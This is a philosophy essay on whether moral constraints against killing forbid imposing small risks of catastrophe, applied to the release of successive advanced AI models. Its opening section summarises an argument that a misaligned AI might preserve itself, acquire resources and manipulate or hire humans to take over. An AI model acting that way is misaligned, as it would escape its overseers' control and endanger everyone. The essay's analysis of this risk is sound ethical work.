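# Is it wrong to impose a small chance of catastrophe? Moral constraints on risk and the building of advanced AI

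## The question and the ideas it rests on

Risk imposition is any act that raises the probability of harm to someone else, such as driving a car or prescribing a drug. Many people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do more good than harm, and philosophers disagree about how that belief applies to an act that only might kill. The disagreement now matters for companies that build advanced AI, because a system that escaped their control could cause a catastrophe, which here means that AI kills everyone or nearly everyone.

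*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), opens with a passenger riding in a taxi with his two closest family members when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, and any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release GPT-5, the company's next large model. Altman too was weighing a hoped-for benefit against the chance of something much worse.

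Häggström sees three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes of the AI release are also far higher, because it might do much more good and might kill eight billion people. Finally, the taxi driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few people or none.

Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. This is easy to accept for the lack of consent but less obvious for the other two, since an unknown probability may turn out to be below 1% as well as above it, and a trade can get better or worse when its benefits and harms both grow. The taxi jump is also an unusually bad trade. A passenger with forty years left to live who takes a 1% chance of death loses about 146 days on average and gains five minutes,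 so comparing the expected loss with the gain is enough to reject the jump, without appealing to a moral ban on killing. With AI, the benefits might be large enough for this comparison to favour going ahead, and then it matters a great deal whether the comparison settles what one may do.

Häggström's argument that an AI system might kill people has three premises: that it is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, that people can do so in the not-too-distant future, and that such a machine, unless its makers align its goals with human values, may form very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The premise about goals rests on two older ideas. One is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, even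 an absurd one such as making paperclips. The other is that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. Häggström argues that it would not need a body, since it could manipulate or hire humans to act for it. All of this is disputed. Häggström himself calls the timing open to reasonable debate, and Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard argument rests on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument survives. The moral question arises even while these disputes are unsettled, as long as there is a real chance that all the premises are true.

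### Constraints against killing

A surgeon has five patients who are dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Suppose that killing the healthy patient would have no other significant effects. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, seem bound to let the surgeon kill him, because five people would live and one would die. Nearly everyone else finds the killing repugnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) presents this case, called Transplant, as a standard reason for thinking that results are not all that matters.

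A constraint is a moral ban on a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when breaking it would bring about more good. Deontology is the family of moral theories that accept constraints. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that a constraint can forbid someone to kill one innocent person even when that is the only way to stop other people from killing many more. A constraint therefore differs from a goal of minimizing killings. Critics find this paradoxical and ask why, if killing is so bad, one should not kill once to prevent five killings. Deontologists commonly answer that each person has a special responsibility for what he or she does, and that wrongs to different people do not simply add up.

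Deontologists disagree about how firm constraints are. Roman Catholic theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note in *Deontological ethics* that other deontologists permit breaking a constraint when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe (in the ordinary sense of the word). The amount of good at which breaking a constraint becomes permissible is its stakes threshold. A moderate deontologist might hold that it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. Nobody has explained very well why the threshold should be a thousand rather than nine hundred.

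### Doing, allowing and intending

Whether a constraint applies to an AI developer at all depends on what the developer does and what it intends.

Pushing a swimmer's head under water does harm, while declining to throw him a life preserver allows it. Most deontologists think that doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, and they usually apply their constraints only to doing harm. A person can do harm even when the outcome of her act was uncertain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a woman adds small doses of poison to her victim's meals, with a 20% chance that he will survive them. If he dies, she has killed him. The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing from allowing by asking whether a person starts or sustains the sequence of events that leads to harm, or only fails to stop it. By that test, a company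 that trains and releases a dangerous system does any harm that results, rather than merely allowing it.

Even if someone else would build the same system anyway, a developer that builds it is doing something, not merely allowing it to happen. Häggström lists the thought that someone else would build it among the probable motives of AI companies. In an example from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer, Franz, tortures a prisoner to death. Had he stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Franz has still killed the prisoner, and the presence of Hans makes his act no less wrong. A developer has a better argument if it claims to be more careful than its rivals, so that its taking part lowers the danger for everyone. But that argument concerns the size of the risk, not who imposes it.

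Another objection is that the AI system would do the killing, not the company. Some deontologists treat helping another agent to cause harm as less serious than causing it oneself. If terrorists threaten to kill a man's family unless he drives them to the place where they will kill a policeman, then on this account he can drive them there without breaking the constraint against killing. It is unclear whether an AI system counts as another agent in this sense. Warren Quinn thought that the action of an object can count as one's own doing. He imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track but lets it run because he wants to get where it is going. On Quinn's view the passenger kills, and a company that runs an AI system for its own purposes seems similar to him. Fiona Woollard has argued, however, that how the distinction applies to the designers of machines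 depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish. Still, it would be strange if a company could escape a constraint by making its product more autonomous.

According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to an end. A bomber pilot who attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale intends their deaths, whereas one who attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby, foresees the deaths without intending them. A developer of a possibly misaligned AI system is plainly more like the second pilot, if it is like either, because it does not aim at anyone's death and a catastrophe would defeat every purpose it has.

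Not intending a harm does little on its own to excuse causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a physician who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, which is unjustified even if he intends only to relieve the pain. The good must be in proportion to the harm, and the person who causes the harm must try to reduce it, even if doing so burdens him. A developer that could lower the danger by moving more slowly would therefore need a reason not to slow down.

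Intention does matter to what the constraint covers. Some deontologists apply their constraint only to intended killing, so they can let good consequences justify an act that merely risks death. Others prohibit only using people as means, and an AI developer does not use the people it endangers, since their deaths would contribute nothing to its ends. Neither group need accept a constraint against what the developer does, though both can still condemn a risk that is out of proportion to the good. The constraint therefore applies to AI developers only if it covers unintended killing. One reason to draw it that widely is that a motorist who runs over a pedestrian without noticing has undoubtedly killed her.

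A person can intend to impose a risk without intending the harm. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient deliberately exposes him to the operation's risks because they are smaller than the risk of not operating. An AI developer could claim the same excuse only if its system lowered the total risk to the people it endangers.

### The puzzle of risk

In Transplant, the surgeon knows that the healthy patient will die. In real life, people who endanger others seldom know that anyone will die, and it is hard to say what a constraint against killing requires when they don't.

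A moral constraint on risk cannot forbid every act that might kill. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of hitting a pedestrian, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats a ban on such trips as clearly excessive. Staying at home may not help either, since almost anything a person does could lead to a death. Häggström notes that even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He puts the chance above 10<sup>-30</sup> and sees no reason to worry about it. In a 2012 survey, Hayenhjelm and Wolff call this the problem of paralysis, since practically nobody could do anything if everyone had a right against every risk.

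The constraint also cannot be limited to acts that are certain to kill. A man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger for amusement. The chance that the gun won't fire is five in six, so a ban only on such acts would permit what he does. It would also permit what the poisoner does, and it would forbid almost nothing, since guns jam and people survive terrible injuries.

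Whether an act is wrong depends on the chances at the time of acting, not on how it turns out, so the man with the revolver does wrong even if the chamber is empty. An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and a choice of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If results determined the right choice, she should prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Yet she should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug.

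Consequentialists assess such choices by giving each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and the patient's death −100. Drugs B and C then each come to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A comes to 90. This approach treats a risk of death as a fraction of a death. On this view, the trip to the airport is permissible because the fraction is tiny and the trip is useful, but the game with the revolver is wrong because no amusement is worth a sixth of a stranger's life.

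Consequentialists do not face the puzzle, because their calculation does not require a line between harming someone and risking harm. They have other problems, notably that a tiny probability of an enormous outcome can outweigh everything else in the sum. Deontologists cannot adopt the method unchanged, because it also implies that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient.

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this leaves deontologists with little to say about AI. He argues that building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) only raises the possibility of deaths, as driving to work does, so a deontologist could hardly oppose it without hypocrisy. Decker is right that risk alone does not settle the question. But if it were enough that the deaths are only possible, the man with the revolver would have a defence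 too. A deontologist needs a principle that permits driving to work but forbids what the man with the revolver does, and then has to work out whether that principle permits building advanced AI.

Philosophers have proposed four principles of this sort. The ban on killing might apply only above a certain probability, or it might cover every risk of death, with a strength proportional to the probability. People might have a right not to be put at risk, or a risk might be permissible only if it can be justified to each person who bears it. How these principles apply to AI depends on four disputed questions: which probability counts and how low it must be, whether the deaths that AI might prevent can justify the risk, whether everyone can consent to a risk that everyone bears, and whether developers could compensate people for bearing it.

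## The view that the ban applies above a certain probability

Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is always wrong must also judge acts that only might kill. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives such an absolutist three options: ban every act that has any chance of killing, ban only acts that are certain to kill, or choose a probability in between and ban the acts above it. That probability is the risk threshold, usually written *t*. Nothing can justify an act whose chance of killing is above *t*, but good enough consequences can justify an act whose chance is below it.

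Banning every action that has any chance of violating a moral constraint leads to the problem of paralysis. Huemer gives the example of a ban on breaking promises. Anything a person does might break a promise she made years ago and has forgotten, so if any chance of breaking one is banned, she isn't permitted to do anything.

An absolutist who defends this strict option by banning only intended harm, because people usually know what they intend, still faces Huemer's three options. A person can intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent. If it is always wrong to harm the innocent deliberately and sometimes right to harm an attacker, the absolutist must say how sure a person has to be that someone is an attacker before shooting him.

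Banning only certain killing has the opposite defect, since it would permit even the game with the revolver.

These two failures make the best case for a threshold. If the ban covers some uncertain killings but not others, and if, other things being equal, every chance of killing higher than a forbidden one is also forbidden, then there must be a point at which the ban begins. An absolutist who drives to work and condemns the man with the revolver already has a threshold, even if she can't say what it is. Courts have one too. Huemer's example is the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that no benefit could justify punishing someone known to be innocent. A court that demanded certainty would never punish anybody, so people who agree with Anscombe and still want courts must accept a standard of proof below certainty.

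A threshold also preserves the distinctive feature of a constraint, because no benefit can justify an act whose risk is above it. If the chance that a new AI model would kill everyone were above *t*, its developer could not defend releasing it by pointing to the diseases it might cure.

### One skier and two skiers

The best-known objection is in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and he can be stopped only by shooting him dead. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may not know of the danger. Suppose that one ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims but may never kill someone who endangers others innocently. If this ban applies only when the chance that the skier is innocent is above 10%, and that chance is 9%, one ought to shoot.

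Now suppose that two skiers on different paths are each about to kill a different group of ten, and that each has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. A 9% risk of killing an innocent person is below the threshold, so one ought to shoot the first skier, and likewise the second. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance that at least one is innocent. That is above the threshold, so one ought not to shoot both, even though one ought to shoot each.

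Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem. Lowering the threshold does not solve it, because two independent risks just below any threshold together exceed it.

Two acts that are each permissible alone can be wrong together when one changes the effect of the other. Huemer imagines a bomb disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but who will set it off if she cuts both. Shooting one skier doesn't affect the other, so it is hard to see how two shots could be wrong together if each is right whatever happens to the other skier.

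Some absolutists would allow the skier to be killed even if he is innocent. Anscombe, for example, allowed the killing of innocent people who threaten others. Huemer therefore prefers the example of criminal trials. Each conviction may meet the standard of proof, yet a court system that convicts enough people is virtually certain to punish some who are innocent. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it seems wrong to set up a system knowing that it will punish innocent people.

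In these cases someone certainly gets shot or punished, and the doubt is about whether he is innocent. The arithmetic is the same for AI, where the people at risk are certainly innocent but might not die.

### Limits on a series of acts

A natural reply is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything a person does. Someone who has shot the first skier must then spare the second, because shooting both would exceed the threshold. Patrick Hawley proposed a rule of this kind in 2008. It excludes every option, including combinations of acts, whose chance of breaking the constraint is too high, and the person then chooses among the rest.

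Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, answers with the case of a doctor who must treat thirty patients. Each has a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance with drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. The chance that drug A suits all thirty is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%, so giving it to everyone is about 96% likely to harm someone. A ban on any course of action with more than a 95% chance of harming someone would rule this out, even though it is plainly the best option and every patient would want drug A.

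This problem gets worse as the series gets longer. Suppose that courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was at most one in 10,000, a thousandth of what a 10% threshold allows. If every conviction carried that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 10% after little more than a thousand convictions, and the courts would have to stop.

It is also unclear whose convictions should count. If everyone's convictions count, a jury might have to acquit a defendant because of what other juries did last year. If only a juror's own convictions count, then, as Huemer points out, one jury might need a 95% probability of guilt to convict, while another, whose members had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent, might need 99%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, likewise finds it implausible that a risk could be permissible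 for one person but not for another merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

### Constraints owed to individuals

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued in 2008 that a threshold is defensible if constraints protect individuals. Each skier can object to the 9% chance that he is innocent, but nobody can object to the 17% chance that at least one of them is, because the pair is not a further person with rights. On this account one may shoot both. The account also permits courts to punish, since a system that is certain to punish some innocent people can still keep the risk to each person low.

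The reply works only if different people bear the different risks. Lee-Stronach tests it on a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing its own drug. If each drug has a 9% chance of harming her and the threshold is 10%, each treatment is permissible. But the three together have a 25% chance of harming her, and she can object to that herself. Huemer notices the same problem but grants that it may seem less troubling because such cases are rarer.

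Huemer also objects that a rule based only on each person's risk ignores how many people die. He imagines a soldier who is fighting a just war under a 10% threshold and has two ways to end it, either of which would save many more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing its million innocent inhabitants. No inhabitant of the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule permits the soldier to destroy the city but forbids him to shoot the brother. An individualist could add a limit on the total number of deaths, but this would bring back the summing across people that the reply was supposed to avoid.

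### Where a threshold could come from

Critics also call any particular threshold arbitrary. They ask why a 28% chance of wrongdoing should be forbidden if a 27% chance is acceptable. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it is at least as likely to produce a result at least that good, and for some level it is more likely to. This makes choosing the dominated option hard to defend.

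In Tarsney's example, a man has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. His enjoyment of the game would be worth 20, and his enjoyment of painting would be worth 5. Keeping a promise counts for more than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than losing any amount of enjoyment. If there is a 50% chance that he made the promise, his options compare as follows.

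| Chance of a result at least as good as… | breaking a promise | an afternoon worth 5 | an afternoon worth 20 | keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Going to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting's figure is at least as high as the game's in every column and higher in two, so painting dominates. If the chance of a promise falls to 49%, going to the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates. The 50% threshold in this case follows from the comparison, so nobody has to choose it. The argument also works for a moderate deontologist who gives promises a very large but finite weight.

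This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but 50% is far too high for killing. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not be comfortable with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He presents the result as a minimum, which deontologists may tighten on other grounds. The threshold also falls when the benefits are uncertain. If there is a one-in-three chance that the man's team will lose and spoil his afternoon, the threshold drops to 40%, and with enough uncertainty about everything else at stake it can approach zero. The principle therefore does not give AI developers a definite number. In its simplest form it offers little protection, because it would forbid releasing a model only if the model had at least a 50% chance of killing everyone.

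### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some defenders of absolute constraints go further and treat very unlikely outcomes as if they could not happen. They do so to avoid the conclusion that a one-in-a-billion risk of killing is exactly as bad as a certain killing. That conclusion follows if killing is infinitely bad, because a fraction of infinity is still infinite.

Lee-Stronach avoids infinities by ranking moral considerations. An official choosing a speed limit for self-driving cars compares her options by public safety first, and considers passengers' satisfaction only to break a tie. Safety then has absolute priority, and she can still tell large risks from small ones. But even a tiny difference in safety now decides the choice. Suppose that raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of an outcome that scores −1,000 for safety, while keeping it has a 45% chance of one that scores −2. The expected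 loss is 1 if she raises the limit and 0.9 if she keeps it, so she must keep it no matter how much passengers would gain from raising it.

Lee-Stronach would let the official drop the 0.1% possibility from her calculation, which makes raising the limit the safer choice. He argues that because people have limited time and attention, a rule of ignoring very unlikely outcomes can serve public safety better than a rule of considering all of them. In this example he ignores any possibility with a probability below 1%. He would set the cut-off partly by the stakes, so it could be much lower where everyone might die.

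Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that it is a mistake to ignore even remote possibilities, because what a person ignores depends on how finely she divides them. He imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles and who ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's would then hit a building with 100 civilians, so he is not permitted to fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. An AI developer could likewise ignore the risk of its model killing everyone by dividing that risk into enough different ways it might happen, each with a probability below the threshold.

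A person who ignores small risks also has no reason to reduce them. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician ignores risks below one in 500,000. She can give an ordinary vaccine with a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient or a dyed one that is a hundred times deadlier. Both risks fall below her threshold, so she has no reason to prefer the ordinary one. Similarly, a driver who ignores the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work would be just as willing to drive a car rigged to set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit someone. In the case of AI, this would mean treating a small chance of killing everyone the same as an equal chance of killing one person.

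Ignoring a possibility distorts other decisions too. Barrington describes a man who has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate is at home. The housemate sleeps at home one night a year, so the man ignores the chance that the housemate is there. A friend offers him a bet that costs a cent and pays a billion dollars if the housemate is at home. The man turns it down because he ignores that chance. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored the chance of catastrophe would see no value in a safeguard that helps only once a catastrophe has begun.

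These objections do not apply to a threshold that only lifts the ban. On Huemer's definition, a risk below *t* still counts as a bad consequence, so the clinician should still choose the safer vaccine. Barrington's own proposal is similar in that we first discard the acts that carry too high a risk of violating a duty, then choose among the rest by expected value. This is a better way to use a threshold than treating small risks as zero. But if the threshold applies to each act separately, a long enough series of acts can add up to a large risk even though each act falls below it.

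### Successive AI models

Releasing one AI model after another is such a series. Häggström supposes that Altman accepts a 2% chance of destroying the world when releasing GPT-5. He takes the figure from Scott Aaronson, who had proposed it for AI development as a whole. The same limit would presumably apply to GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from rival companies. After a few dozen releases, Häggström warns, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

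The chance of surviving one release is 98%, and the chance of surviving *n* independent releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The cumulative risk is therefore about 18% after ten releases, 33% after twenty and 51% after thirty-five. To keep the total risk from thirty-five releases to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

This calculation assumes that the thirty-fifth release still carries a 2% risk after thirty-four have gone well, which may be wrong. If, for example, most of the doubt is about whether systems of this kind form dangerous goals at all, each safe release is some evidence that they don't, and the total risk is lower than calculated. But each model is likely to be more capable than the last, and the safe release of a weaker system is only weak evidence that a stronger one is safe.

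The argument that constraints protect individuals does not help developers here. The two skiers' risks could not be added together because they fell on different people. A catastrophe that kills everyone threatens the same people each time, so someone exposed to the whole series faces the full 51% risk herself. She is like the patient with three conditions, except that she is healthy and her situation is not rare. Lee-Stronach's discussion of priorities also supports adding the risks together. He suggests that when a danger is spread evenly over a whole population, as with a nuclear disaster, an official may care only about the overall probability of the disaster, whatever its cause. If so, it makes no difference which model would cause the catastrophe.

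### What counts as one act

Whether thirty-five releases break a 10% threshold still depends on whether they count as one act or thirty-five. Tarsney would judge each choice separately. Deontologists refuse to tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later, and he takes this to show that they do not trade off one choice against others. On his view, a series of acts is therefore permissible if each act in it is. He counts acts as separate choices when the agent can control their results separately. Someone who could hit both skiers with a single bullet still makes two choices, because she could have shot either one alone. Each release would also be a separate choice, since a company can release one model and hold back the next.

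Tarsney admits that this has the strange consequence that the marksman may kill both skiers only if he could also have killed just one. If the only possible shot would hit both, he makes a single choice that carries a 17% risk, so he must let twenty people die. Similarly, a company may release thirty-five models one by one but may not bind itself in advance to release all thirty-five, even if people face the same risk either way.

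Judging each choice separately also lets people avoid the ban by dividing a large act into small ones. A company could split a release into a limited trial, a launch in one country and a launch everywhere else, each with a fraction of the 2% risk. Lee-Stronach objects to a similar result for charitable giving, where paying in instalments would change the moral value of a donation that did the same good. But he also rejects the view that acts must always be judged together, because remote and irrelevant past acts would then affect what a person may do today.

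Treating the company as the unit is no better. Suppose five companies release seven models each. At 2% per model, each company imposes a total risk of about 13%, so all five would satisfy a 20% threshold while everyone on Earth faced the full 51% risk. If the whole industry is the unit, the 51% risk exceeds the threshold, but a careful company may then have to stop because its rivals have used up the permitted risk. Huemer found the same problem with juries, although a government that licensed all five companies could not make this complaint, because it would be deciding on the whole series itself.

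A more promising approach is to consider what someone is deciding at the time. When a company considers its twentieth release, the risks of the first nineteen are mostly past. If those models turned out to be safe, nobody will die from them, and the new release adds a 2% risk. Holding the earlier risks against the company would be as odd as raising the standard of proof for a juror who has served on many trials. But a company that decides today to release every model with a risk under 2% is adopting a policy, and it can work out the combined risk of the releases that policy would allow. People alive today can object to that policy as well as to the next release.

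The idea that constraints protect individuals gives sensible results for courts and for AI when it is applied to policies. A sound court system will punish some innocent people, but each person's risk of being one of them stays small. A policy of thirty-five AI releases, at a 2% risk each, gives each person a 51% chance of being killed, which is higher than any threshold for killing that a believer in constraints is likely to accept.

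This does not remove all the vagueness, because someone still has to decide how far ahead a policy extends. Five releases at 2% carry a total risk of 9.6% and six carry 11.4%, so a company could stay under a 10% threshold indefinitely by planning five releases at a time. Huemer's soldier still shows that a limit on each person's risk cannot be all there is to morality. But the soldier's case depends on spreading a risk over people most of whom will live, which is impossible if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

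### What the critics conclude

Jackson, Smith and Huemer think the agglomeration problem counts against absolute constraints themselves, so they were not looking for a better threshold. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to deontology, has an argument that shows how strong their case is. Suppose that someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people, each acting alone, may do the same, although it is 99.996% certain that at least one innocent person will die. If a thousand people may do it once each, one person may do it a thousand times in her life. If so, she may do it all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button that does the same. It can hardly matter if the separate buttons are then taken away, nor can it matter if exactly ten innocent people are now certain to die, or if she knows their names. So she may kill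 ten people she can name in order to save ten thousand, which is what an absolutist denies.

Each step looks small, but an absolutist has to reject one of them. Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step that removes the separate buttons, even though whether it is right to kill would then depend on how a machine is wired.

Lee-Stronach offers absolutists a different reply. He agrees with Smith and Jackson about theories that forbid an act without regard to the alternatives. But he argues that few theories do this, and that a theory can forbid an act because of how it compares with the person's other options. An absolutist could then say that a doctor should choose the treatment least likely to do harm, even when every treatment might. This is a real defence, but it replaces a developer's fixed limit with a ban that depends on how dangerous the alternatives to its model are.

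Huemer thinks it is simpler to give up absolute constraints and keep moderate ones, which a large enough good can outweigh. A moderate constraint has finite weight, so a chance of breaking it can count for a fraction of that weight, and no threshold is needed. He grants that some deontologists will find this too weak, but he sees no evidence for preferring their stricter position to a moderate one that avoids the problem. However, Smith and Jackson argued in a second paper, published in 2016, that moderate deontology faces the same problem.

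## The view that the ban weakens in proportion to the probability

A moderate deontologist thinks that killing an innocent person is wrong unless enough good depends on it. This stakes threshold can differ between constraints, so that one may lie to save a few people but may not kill to save them. The threshold for killing has to be high. Cook argues in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017) that the theory would hardly count as deontological if small benefits could override the constraint. Thomas Nagel suggested fifty innocent lives as an example of a threshold for killing. Cook adds that killing is still wrong to some degree when the threshold is met, so it can be fitting for the killer to feel regret and make amends.

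As Huemer pointed out, a constraint of this kind has a finite weight, which a deontologist can multiply by the probability of harm. Suppose a person may kill someone only to save more than 100 others. The constraint then weighs as much as 100 lives, and a 1% chance of killing someone weighs a hundredth as much, or one life. So a person may take that chance only to save more than one life. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, calls this the multiplicative model and argues that deontologists should reject it.

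Its main advantage is that it seems to avoid the agglomeration problem. Suppose the skier who is about to kill ten people has a 9% chance of being innocent, and killing a guilty attacker counts for nothing. Shooting him then counts as losing 0.09 × 100 = 9 lives and saves ten, so one ought to shoot. Shooting both skiers counts as losing 18 and saves twenty, so one ought to shoot both. If each had an 11% chance of being innocent, one ought to shoot neither. The verdict on the pair always matches the verdict on each skier, because adding the second skier doubles both the losses and the lives saved.

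### Lazar's decision theory for deontologists

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives the fullest defence of this approach. His *In dubious battle* (2018) considers a probability cut-off for killing, modelled on the criminal courts' standard of proof, and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. In *Duty and Doubt*, he builds the alternative on two claims. The first, Ranking, is that people can at least roughly compare the reasons for and against an act. The second, Linear Discounting, is that a reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies. For instance, firefighters considering a controlled burn should weigh the protection it will give if the weather holds against the disaster it will cause if the wind changes, each multiplied by its probability.

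This resembles the consequentialist's calculation, but the numbers measure how strong a person's reasons are, and some reasons apply only to particular people. The surgeon in Transplant has a stronger reason not to kill than to prevent deaths, so he can add up his reasons without concluding that he should take the healthy patient's organs.

Lazar also rejects the consequentialist's rule that one must always choose the option with the highest total. He thinks a man may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two, and may save his own son from one trolley rather than ten strangers from another, but may not save his son by diverting a trolley towards two people. These judgements are inconsistent if all reasons are weighed on a single scale. Lazar explains them by distinguishing reasons that make an act permissible from reasons that make it obligatory. One rule he proposes lets a person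 choose a worse option if every better one would require an unreasonable sacrifice from her. This rule probably doesn't justify a release that failed the calculation, even if holding the model back would cost the company money. It is hard to see lost profits as an unreasonable sacrifice for sparing people a serious risk of death.

The usual argument for counting a reason in exact proportion to its probability is that doing so gives the best results in the long run. Lazar agrees with Tenenbaum that deontologists cannot accept this argument, since they deny that good results generally justify breaking a constraint. He offers two others. First, rules that give special treatment to probabilities above or below some cut-off give different answers depending on how finely one divides the possibilities, which is the problem Barrington found with ignoring small risks. Second, the calculation multiplies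 a probability by a weight, so adjusting the weight can produce any verdict that adjusting the probability could. Lazar thinks the probability should reflect only the evidence, so any moral reason to treat a risk differently belongs in the weight.

*Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) makes an adjustment of this kind. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building for profit and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had good evidence that the building was empty and put the chance that someone was there at 1%. In another, she heard a voice, which might have been a television, and put the chance at 80%. By going ahead at 80%, Allie shows that she values not killing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. If she goes ahead at 1%, she might value it at up to 100 times the profit. Lazar concludes that taking the bigger risk shows Bruce more disrespect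 and makes killing him a graver wrong, although he dies either way. On Lazar's view, then, the weight of the constraint itself rises with the probability.

### What the calculation implies for AI

Suppose a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 80 million. If each expected death counts as much as 100 lives saved, releasing the system is permissible only if it would save more than eight billion lives, but there are only eight billion people to save.

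In general, the number of lives saved must exceed the probability of catastrophe times eight billion, times the factor by which killing outweighs saving. The factor of 100 is only an illustration. Nagel's example implies a factor of 50, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 1,000 to explain the same approach. A factor of 1 would mean there was no constraint. The table shows how many lives the system would have to save.

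| Factor | 0.01% chance of catastrophe | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| 10 | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million | 8 billion |
| 50 | 40 million | 400 million | 4 billion | 40 billion |
| 100 | 80 million | 800 million | 8 billion | 80 billion |
| 1,000 | 800 million | 8 billion | 80 billion | 800 billion |

Since AI cannot save more people than are alive, the model puts a ceiling on the risk that saving lives can justify. With a factor of 100, even saving everyone now alive could not justify a 1% chance of killing everyone. With a factor of 1,000 the ceiling is 0.1%, and with a factor of 10 it is 10%. A developer could justify a higher risk only by counting something other than lives saved, such as longer lives or the interests of future generations.

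The ceiling is no better justified than the factor used to set it, and the philosopher Anthony Ellis has argued that any choice of factor is arbitrary. In his example, hijackers will blow up a plane with 400 passengers unless someone commits a murder. A moderate deontologist would probably forbid the murder if it saved one passenger and allow it if it saved all 400, but Ellis sees no principled way to say where between those numbers it becomes permissible. He thinks that the wrongness of killing and the badness of its results can't be measured on a common scale. Cook replies that ordinary moral intuitions can settle roughly where the threshold lies, and that an act need not switch suddenly from wrong to right.

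Lazar has a stronger reply to the claim that there is no common measure. Imagine that setting off a bomb would save a national park but might kill someone. If a human life and the beauty of the park were incomparable, even a tiny chance of killing someone would leave no rational way to decide, and the problem of paralysis would return. This is a good reason to think that killing has some weight relative to other things, but it leaves the weight unknown. If we know only that the factor lies between 10 and 1,000, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

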